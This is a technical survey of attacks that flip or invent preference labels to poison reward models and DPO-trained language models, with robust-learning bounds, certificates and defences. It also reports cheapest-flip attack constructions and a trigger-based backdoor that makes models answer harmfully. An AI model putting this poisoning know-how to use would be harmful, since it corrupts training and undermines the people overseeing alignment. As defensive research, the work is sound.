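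In the 60% example, trimming discards 5 of every 40 labels that favour B. This raises the rate to 60/95, or 63%, and the estimated gap to 0.54. If nobody tampered with the labels, this is a worse estimate than 0.41. Trimming can't help much here because all the labels are for the same comparison, so there is nothing else to check them against. It works better when many different comparisons depend on the same few parameters, because false labels may then conflict with the rest.

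The guarantee for the parameters requires *uniform coverage*, which means that the compared trajectories differ in every direction of feature space. A number ξ measures how much they differ in the least covered direction. With enough data, the distance between the estimate and θ* is at most

C · (η/ξ) · exp(2L + √ln(1/(2qη))),

where C is an unspecified constant, L is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector, and q is the probability that the guarantee fails. The bound is almost proportional to η, but it also requires ξ to be at least 5η.

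This bound is too loose to serve as a certificate. In a task with one step, ten features and L = 1, the best possible ξ is 0.1, so η can't exceed 2%. With η = 1% and q = 5%, the bound is about 10 even if C is only 1, but no two permitted parameter vectors are more than 6.3 apart.

If the attacker can alter only labels, the defender doesn't need to trim. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves this for tasks with a single decision, such as answering a prompt. Under uniform coverage, ordinary logistic regression has a parameter error of order κη/ξ, plus a term that vanishes with more data, because flipping any single label can change the fit only by a limited amount.

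Zhou and colleagues also found that the 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' proof had dropped the factor κ. The 95% example shows that every correct bound needs this factor. The 2026 version instead has the factor exp(2L), which depends on the length of the features but not on the size of θ*, so it is large enough only if reward gaps stay below about 2L.

Privacy protection can increase the effect of corruption. Some systems randomly flip a known share of labels to hide what each user chose, and the learner corrects for the flips on average. At a common setting, the system flips 27% of labels, and the correction multiplies deviations in the observed rate by 2.16. If the attacker alters 5% of the labels after the random flipping, the uncertainty in the true rate grows from 5 to 10.8 percentage points, and the defender in the 60% example could no longer tell which option is better. If the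 attacker acts before the flipping, the uncertainty stays at 5 points.

### Choosing a policy for the worst plausible reward

Without uniform coverage, the estimated parameters may be far from θ* in directions that the data don't cover. Mandal and colleagues therefore compare likelihoods instead of distances. They show that the average log-likelihood of θ* is at most 6ηH√d below that of the estimate, apart from a term that vanishes with more data. All parameter vectors within this allowance form a *confidence set*, which contains θ* with high probability.

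The set can be much wider than necessary. In the 60% example, with one step, one feature and η = 5%, the allowance is 0.3, so the set includes true rates from about 24% to 90%, whereas simple counting gives 55% to 65%.

The learner then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over the confidence set is highest. This *pessimistic* choice resembles the max-min defence of Banihashem and colleagues, but the set of possible rewards comes from a limit on the number of altered points instead of an assumption that the attack is minimal. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the learner measures each policy's reward relative to a reference policy's.

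Suppose a site's standard headline is A. Of its labels, 80% compare headline B with A and 20% compare headline C with A. People seem to prefer B to A 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. An attacker may have altered 5% of all labels.

| Choice | Estimated gain over A | Guaranteed gain over A |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| Always B | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| C 20% of the time, otherwise B | 0.49 | 0.28 |

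A learner that trusts the labels chooses C, which may be worse than A. Choosing B is safer, but the mixture's guarantee is nearly twice B's, because the attacker can't have used the same alterations on both comparisons. To find such a mixture, the learner has to consider whole reward functions, not just a separate range for each headline.

In tasks with many steps, the attacker may also have falsified the transition data. Mandal and colleagues therefore use an existing planning method that tolerates corrupted data, calling it repeatedly as they search the confidence set for the least favourable rewards. If the planner returns only a policy and its estimated value, they have to find the search direction by changing the rewards slightly and planning again. This takes on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/η³ calls, or about 10¹¹ for one step (H = 1), ten features (d = 10) and η = 1%. They also designed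 a planner that returns the average features of its policy. These features give the search direction directly, so about 1/η calls are enough.

### Upper and lower bounds

Weaker coverage conditions require only that the data cover what a good policy does. The *relative condition number* χ measures how badly the data under-represent the features that such a policy encounters. If rewards come from a table, χ is the largest ratio of the share of time the policy spends on a state-action pair to that pair's share of the data. The *generalised coverage ratio* ν is a similar measure, but neither condition implies the other.

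The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that vanish with more data. Policy loss is the total true reward lost per episode.

| Result and coverage | Reward-parameter error | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, uniform | e^(2L) η^(1−o(1)) / ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)) e^(2L) η^(1−o(1)) / ξ |
| Same, relative condition number | No distance bound | H²dκ√(χη) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(χη)^(1/4) |
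| Same, generalised coverage ratio | No distance bound | νκH²d^(3/2)√η |
| Zhou and colleagues, uniform | κη/ξ | κη/ξ |
| Same, relative condition number | κ√η, in covered directions | κ√(dχη) |

The exponent 1 − o(1) approaches 1 as η falls. Zhou and colleagues' results cover only altered labels and single decisions. With uniform coverage, the loss of their policy is at most twice the parameter error, for the same reason that knowing rewards to within δ limits the loss to 2δ.

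The exponent of η strongly affects the bound. When η is 0.01, √η is 0.1 and η^(1/4) is 0.32. To halve the bound, the defender has to reduce η by a factor of 2 if the bound scales with η, 4 if it scales with √η, and 16 if it scales with η^(1/4).

No method can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to η. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case policy loss is at least of order dHη, even if the attacker alters only rewards and the learner has unlimited data. In a table with d state-action pairs, at least one pair gets at most 1/d of the data. An attacker who corrupts only that pair's data can shift its average reward by dη. If another pair's reward lies halfway between the true and shifted values, the learner can't tell which of the two pairs is better.

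Zhang and colleagues contrast this dependence on d with standard problems in robust statistics, such as estimating a mean, where the error need not grow with the dimension. Here the learner has to solve d separate estimation problems, and the attacker can concentrate all the corrupted data on one of them.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a similar lower bound when the attacker's limit is on the total size ζ of the corruption rather than the number of altered points. With n data points, the loss is at least of order dζ/n, even if the learner knows ζ. The paper also gives an upper bound that nearly matches this.

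Under uniform coverage, ξ can't exceed about 1/d, so an upper bound of order η/ξ is at least of order dη. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree closely in their dependence on η and d, though not on H. With weaker coverage, the upper bound scales with √η and the lower bound with η, and nobody has shown whether this gap can be closed. These lower bounds apply to learners that receive numerical rewards, but Zhou and colleagues conjecture that η/ξ is also the best possible rate for learning from preferences.

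### Several agents with their own preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to n agents. Each pair of trajectories has n labels, one for each agent's preference. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium among the agents' policies. The *Nash gap* measures how far it falls short, by summing what each agent could gain by deviating alone.

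The data must cover the equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, because the learner has to know that no agent gains by deviating. Under this condition, the Nash gap is of order n√η, and uniform coverage improves this to nη^(1−o(1)). Apart from the factor n, these are the best rates that Mandal and colleagues obtained for one agent.

Both algorithms must compare all joint policies, which is infeasible in most games. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which a common plan coordinates the agents and no agent gains by rejecting the plan in advance. Their algorithm for finding these keeps the √η rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

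### A cap on the number of flips

Other recent work limits the number of flipped labels instead of their share. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a learner that gets one comparison in each of K episodes, where an attacker can flip at most C comparisons. The objective is the average result in the worst share α of outcomes. The learner's regret is of order d√(K/α) + dC/α, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the preference model. Because the flips add a separate term, up to about √K of them barely change the regret. If C is a fixed fraction of K, however, the average regret per episode doesn't fall to zero as K grows.

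Ni and Lai achieve this by giving less weight to comparisons about which the learner is still uncertain. Without such weights, regret can be much greater. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that a standard algorithm that treats corrupted comparisons as clean can have regret of order C√K, where C is now the total size of the corruption. With K = 10,000 rounds, a total corruption of 100 can be enough to make regret the same order as the number of rounds.

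Many developers skip the reward function and train a language model directly on the comparisons, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) develops a defence for a simple class of DPO policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in the features up to normalisation. For these policies, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. The defender can compute this amount without knowing whether the label is genuine. The defence removes the K pairs for which a flip would shift the gradient most, where K is the assumed maximum number of flips. A softer version reduces their weight instead.

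Yang and colleagues bound how far the policy learned with trimming can be from the one ordinary DPO would have learned from clean data. The bound holds for every choice of at most K flips, as long as training stays within a limited region. But their explicit formula doesn't show that trimming helps. Without trimming, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest shifts divided by the number of pairs, and the formula for the trimmed method adds other terms to this same quantity.

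The experiments are more encouraging for some attacks. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels in a human preference dataset and measured how far the resulting policy diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, the divergence was 0.118 with trimming and regularisation and 0.130 with regularisation alone. With fewer flips, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack.

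### Voting among separately trained policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers a different kind of guarantee, which works with any training algorithm and requires neither linear rewards nor a coverage condition. The defender divides the trajectories into u separate parts, assigning each one by a fixed rule that depends only on that trajectory, and trains one policy on each part. In every state, the policies vote on the action.

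Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one part, and so only one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. If the leading action is more than 2K votes ahead, K changes can't alter the outcome, since each can move only one vote from the leader to a rival. With 50 policies and a vote of 38 to 12, the lead is 26, so the action is safe against 12 changes. The argument also works in reverse, so a defender who holds the poisoned data can conclude that the clean data would have led to the same action.

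This certificate guarantees only that the action is unchanged. The action may still be a bad one, since policies trained on clean data can choose badly, especially when each is trained on only a fraction of the data. The guarantee also covers a fixed number of changes rather than a fraction of the dataset. Fifty policies can withstand at most about 25 changes, however large the dataset. With 10,000 trajectories, an η of 1% allows 100 changes, enough to affect every policy. Splitting the data into more parts increases the number of changes tolerated but leaves less data for each policy.

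Wu and colleagues also compute a minimum total reward for deterministic environments with a fixed starting state. They start with the path that the policies take without poisoning and gradually raise K. Whenever another action could win the vote, they also follow the path it leads to. The guarantee is the lowest total reward over all these paths. To check whether an action could win, they have to compare it with all its rivals at once. If three actions have 20, 18 and 12 votes, changing five votes could put the third ahead of the first, but putting it ahead of both takes six changes when ties go against it.

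Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes over several recent states to increase the lead in critical states. This helped in the game Freeway, where good actions change slowly, but often not in Breakout or a highway-driving task. Adding up votes this way also makes exact certification harder, because finding the smallest set of actions an attacker could bring about is NP-complete when the number of recent states is fixed.

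### When the assumed fraction is too low

Suppose the defender in the 60% example assumes that η is 5%, but the attacker altered 12% of the labels. The true rate could then be 48%, which would make B better. The defender would still certify that A is better by at least 0.20, and couldn't detect the mistake from the labels. Trimming with too low an η leaves false labels in the data, and the confidence set may no longer contain θ*, in which case pessimism doesn't protect the learner. Setting η too high is safer. According to Yang and colleagues, overestimating the number of flips removes or downweights more clean data, but underestimating it invalidates their guarantee.

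Some methods don't need η to produce a policy. With uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues' logistic regression doesn't use η, so its error depends on the real η rather than the defender's guess. In the voting method, the defender first computes how many changes each action can withstand, then judges whether an attacker could have made more. With either method, the defender still needs a trustworthy cap on the corruption to turn the result into a guarantee about the poisoned data.

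Zhang and colleagues proved that, without full coverage, even choosing a good policy requires knowing η. Suppose 5% of a site's log shows headline 1, which readers apparently always click, and 95% shows headline 2, which they click half the time. If the log is clean, headline 1 is better by 0.5 clicks per visit. If η is 5%, every click on headline 1 may be fake, and headline 2 may be better by 0.5. A learner that doesn't know η but finds the best headline when the data are clean must choose headline 1 from this log, so it loses 0.5 clicks per visit if the clicks on headline 1 are fake.

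A site that can still run new tests can avoid this problem by showing both headlines equally often. An attacker who can alter 5% of the new log can then shift either average by at most 0.1, which is too little to hide a difference of 0.5.

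## The fewest flipped preference labels that change a learned reward

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer option A to option B. An attacker who flips 10 of the labels that favour A creates a tie, and one more flip puts B ahead. Similarly, a learner that sees 60 of 100 labels favour A cannot be sure that A is better if an attacker may have flipped 10 of them. The threshold is the same in both cases because flipping the same labels again restores the clean data.

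If a share p of people prefer A, flipping p − ½ of the labels produces a tie, so 45% of the labels must be flipped when 95% of people prefer A. The defender can compute this margin only from the observed labels. If 60 of 100 labels favour A and an attacker flips 20 of those 60, then 60 favour B, and the margin is 10% both before and after the attack.

Random flips do much less harm. If each label has a 10% chance of flipping, the expected share for A falls from 60% to 58%, and A stays ahead until the chance reaches 50%. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 robust training method that assumes a weaker kind of corruption than they do. Its loss bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, unlike the error from flips an attacker chooses.

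### Labels that affect other comparisons

Suppose the news site again uses bait scores of 0 (plain), ½ (mild) and 1 (full), and learns one number w, the reward per unit of bait. Of 100 labels comparing mild with plain headlines, 60 favour mild, and of 100 comparing full with plain, 69 favour full. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these labels gives a w of about 0.80.

The fitted w depends on the labels only through one sum. Each label that favours the more baiting of two headlines adds the difference in their bait scores to this sum. Here the sum is ½ × 60 + 69 = 99. When the sum is 75, w is zero and all three headlines look equally good, so the attacker has to lower the sum by 24.

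| Attack | Flips, mild against plain | Flips, full against plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make each comparison a tie | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Flip only labels on full headlines | 0 | 24 | 24 |

An attack needs at least 24 flips to succeed, because each flip lowers the sum by at most 1. In the second attack, 60 of 100 labels still favour mild over plain, yet the site learns equal rewards for the two.

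Shared features can also make a comparison harder to change. If the site learned a separate reward for each headline, 10 flips would make mild headlines tie with plain ones. With a single w, a tie takes 24 flips, because the labels on full headlines also support mild ones.

### The cheapest way to produce a given reward

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to many features. The attacker is an annotator who can choose labels but can't change the prompts or the answers. The learner has N comparisons and describes each answer by n features taken from a language model. It fits a linear reward to the labels, then trains a policy on that reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

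Let θ_O be the list of original labels, written as probabilities that the first answer wins, and let θ_A be any list that produces the attacker's target reward. The table Φ holds the feature differences, one column per comparison. Kusaka and colleagues prove that a change ζ in the labels produces the target reward exactly when Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O). The attacker's problem is therefore to

minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1.

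Minimising the sum of absolute label changes is a linear programme with n equations and N unknowns. When N is much larger than n, many different sets of flips lead to the same reward, and some require far less total change than others.

To bound the cost, remove from θ_A − θ_O every part that has no effect on the reward, and call the rest d. The minimum cost is at least

‖d‖₂² / ‖d‖_∞,

the squared Euclidean length of d divided by its largest entry. It is at most the sum of the absolute entries of d, as long as adding d to the original labels keeps every probability between 0 and 1. (Otherwise the upper bound uses a mixture of d and θ_A − θ_O.) For the headlines, d lowers the probability by 0.096 for each label on mild headlines and by 0.192 for each label on full ones. The bounds are then 24 and 28.8, and the true minimum is 24.

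In tests on random data, the lower bound and the sum of the entries of d differed by a factor of three or four. The attacker needed fewer flips than in the original attack only when N was more than about 5n.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features never reduces the number of flips needed to produce a given target reward. In the headline example, making all three rewards equal takes 24 flips with one shared feature and 29 with separate rewards. They conclude that models with more features are more robust, but their result compares attacks that have the same target for the whole reward function. An attacker who cares only about mild and plain headlines needs 24 flips with the shared feature and 10 without it, so extra features can reduce the number of flips a narrower attack needs.

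The lower bound gives the defender a certificate. An untrusted annotator who labelled k comparisons cannot make the learner fit any reward whose lower bound exceeds k. Because flips are reversible, the defender can start from the observed labels and rule out rewards that the clean labels could not have produced. The certificate applies to the reward a learner would have fitted to clean labels, which may differ from the true reward.

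The theory makes the idealised assumptions that the attacker knows the structure of the reward model and can change a label by a fraction, and that the learner finds the exact optimum of its expected loss. If each comparison has only one label, the attacker has to round each fractional change to a flip or no flip. A linear programme of this kind always has an optimal solution with at most n fractional labels, so rounding matters little if the attack needs far more than n flips.

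The guarantee also weakens when the learner trains the features along with the reward. Several reward functions may then fit the labels equally well, and Kusaka and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target is one of them. In the worst case, a single equation replaces the n equations, and the attack can need far fewer flipped labels. They consider this case too pessimistic to describe real training.

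### Whole flips in direct preference optimisation

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study flipped preference labels in direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They use the same simple class of policies as in their work on trimming, so each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount. Let g† be the gradient of the clean data at the target policy. The learner adopts the target exactly when the shifts from the flips add up to −g†.

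This is the same kind of condition as for a linear reward, except that the attacker must flip each label completely or leave it alone. Deciding whether any set of flips works is then NP-hard. A defender can still calculate how many flips are certainly too few. The features have length at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, where β is the DPO setting that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. An attack that leaves a gradient of length at most ε therefore needs at least

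(‖g†‖ − ε) / (2β)

flips. This minimum assumes that all the shifts point the same way. If no shift is longer than b, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them lies between −μ and μ, then K flips can't succeed when

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > b²(K + μK(K − 1)).

If the gradient has length 10, b = 1 and ε = 0, an attacker needs at least 10 flips when μ is 1, at least 21 when μ is 0.2, and at least 100 when all shifts are at right angles to each other. A varied dataset is therefore harder to poison. But μ depends on the two most similar comparisons, so one near-duplicate in a large dataset can bring the minimum back to about 10. A second certificate avoids this weakness by ruling out K flips if ‖g†‖ − ε exceeds √K times the spectral norm of the table of shifts. This norm reflects how strongly the whole dataset lines up in one direction.

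In a small test on real preference data, Yang and colleagues constructed a target that could be reached by flipping the labels of 7 out of 50 comparisons, and their algorithms found those flips. The retrained policy was at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean policy. The test confirms that matching the gradient steers the policy, but it doesn't show that a target chosen for other reasons would need so few flips.

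### Adding pairs instead of flipping labels

An attacker who can't change existing labels may be able to add new ones. If 60 labels prefer A and 40 prefer B, the attacker can create a tie by adding 20 labels for B or by flipping 10 existing ones. Flipping takes half as many labels because each flip removes a label from A and adds one to B.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse an attacker who invents whole preference pairs and can find answers with any desired difference in features (*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*). They give upper bounds on the number of pairs this attacker needs for DPO and for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns a reward model first. The bounds grow in proportion to the number of clean pairs, n̄.

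Yang and colleagues cite this result as showing that the attacker *needs* that many pairs. An upper bound shows only that so many are enough. The lower bound for DPO is roughly

(λ/0.28) × (distance from the reference policy to the target)² − n̄,

where λ is the weight of a penalty on moving away from the reference policy and the distance is between the policies' parameters. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, it comes to about 360 − n̄, which says nothing once there are 360 clean pairs. If there are no clean pairs at all, about 360 invented ones are both necessary and sufficient, apart from a difference in the tolerance allowed.

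The number of new pairs needed must still grow in proportion to n̄ if the features are bounded and the clean data cover every direction. Under these conditions, the clean data's gradient at a fixed target grows with n̄, and each new pair can cancel at most 2β of it.

Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, as the target moves away from the reference policy. That comparison uses the same lower bound, so it also requires a distant target or a small clean dataset.

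### Where attack costs and robust guarantees meet

An upper bound on a robust learner's error implies a minimum fraction of labels that an attacker must alter to cause a given error. Under uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues bound the error in the learned parameters by a multiple of κη/ξ, where η is the fraction of labels altered, κ is large when comparisons are near-unanimous, and ξ is small when coverage is poor. To move the parameters by a distance Δ, an attacker must therefore alter at least a fraction of order ξΔ/κ of the labels.

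The gradient bound for DPO leads to the same expression. With N comparisons, the clean gradient at a distance Δ from the clean optimum is at least Nβ²ξΔ/κ, if κ is the largest value between the two points and there is no extra penalty term. Dividing by the 2β that one flip can contribute, and then by N, gives

η ≥ βξΔ / (2κ).

Some attacks come within a constant factor of this minimum. Suppose a learner has ten unrelated comparisons, each with a tenth of the labels and a 60–40 split. Reversing the majority in one of them requires flipping just over 1% of all labels, compared with just over 10% if every label concerned that comparison. The guarantee also weakens by a factor of ten, because ξ is ten times smaller.

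When coverage is weaker, the guarantees don't match the known lower bounds, because the guarantees scale with √η and the lower bounds with η, where η is the fraction of corrupted labels. Ignoring other factors, a defender can rule out a loss of 0.1 only if η is below 1%, but the attacks behind the lower bounds need 10% of the labels to cause that loss. Nobody has found an attack that causes it with, say, 3%, or proved that none exists.

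Robust guarantees bound the loss from every possible attack, whereas the analyses of label flips start from one target reward or policy. A defender would most like to know the fewest flips that lead to *any* seriously worse policy, and none of these analyses computes that number.

### Measurements on language models

Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. They then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. The table shows the number of comparisons per feature, how many fewer flips they used, and how much longer the answers were than those from a model trained on clean labels.

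| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
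| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts, even though the calculation treated the model's features as fixed and the experiments trained the whole model. A third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features, showed no saving.

The match is weaker for the attack's effect, which should have stayed the same but fell by half in the last row. Rounding may be part of the reason. That attack used about 5,600 flips, and the model has 3,072 features, so a large share of the flips could have been fractions before rounding. An attacker who would accept any reward that favours length, instead of one particular reward, might make answers longer with fewer flips.

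Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested DPO on three models with about 7 billion parameters and 42,537 comparisons. In one kind of attack, the poisoned prompts also contained a trigger, a fixed piece of text meant to make the model behave harmfully whenever it appears. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or about 212 comparisons, Llama 2 reached a rating of 3.42 when the attacker selected which comparisons to poison and 2.26 when they were picked at random. Random poisoning needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43.

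The minimum-flip bounds don't cover this attack, because it changes prompts as well as labels. Similar reasoning still suggests why the attack needs few poisoned examples. Clean data contain no examples with the trigger, so they do little to counteract what the reward model learns about it from the poisoned ones.

Poisoning without a trigger took far more data. Flipping a selected 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%, which on average leaves no preference in the labels. Similarly, if 75% of people agree on a single comparison, flipping either 25% of the labels, all from the majority, or a random 50% would produce a tie.

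Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that models trained with a lower β were easier to poison. This agrees with the minimum fraction βξΔ/(2κ), which falls as β falls if the change in the policy's parameters and the other quantities stay the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that a lower β may instead raise the number of flips needed, because each flip then shifts the gradient less, but this holds only for a fixed g†, and g† shrinks when β falls.

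### Finding the altered labels

A flipped label looks the same as a label from someone who preferred the other answer, so a detector has to rely on patterns across many comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict flips clearly separated altered labels from unaltered ones when the probability of a flip depended on features of the data, such as length. But such flips resemble systematic annotation errors, and an attacker who knows the detector could avoid the pattern it has learned. According to Kusaka and colleagues, two earlier studies of deliberate label flipping found that existing defences gave only limited protection.

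Yang and colleagues propose a trimming defence that removes the comparisons where a flip would matter most, whether or not their labels were altered. When they flipped a random 30% of 160,000 labels, about 30% of the removed comparisons had altered labels, the share expected by chance. Trimming reduced the policy's divergence from one trained on clean data only slightly, from 0.041 to 0.039.

When the attacker flipped exactly the labels that matter most to the learned reward, trimming removed all of them, because the attacker and defender used the same ranking. The remaining divergence of 0.018 came entirely from losing useful data, since trimming a clean dataset just as heavily produced the same divergence.

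The attack aimed at a particular target policy didn't follow that ranking. Without a defence, it moved the policy's parameters 30.7 away from those learned from clean data. Trimming alone increased the distance slightly, to 32.3. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy reduced it to 21.2, still far from the clean result.
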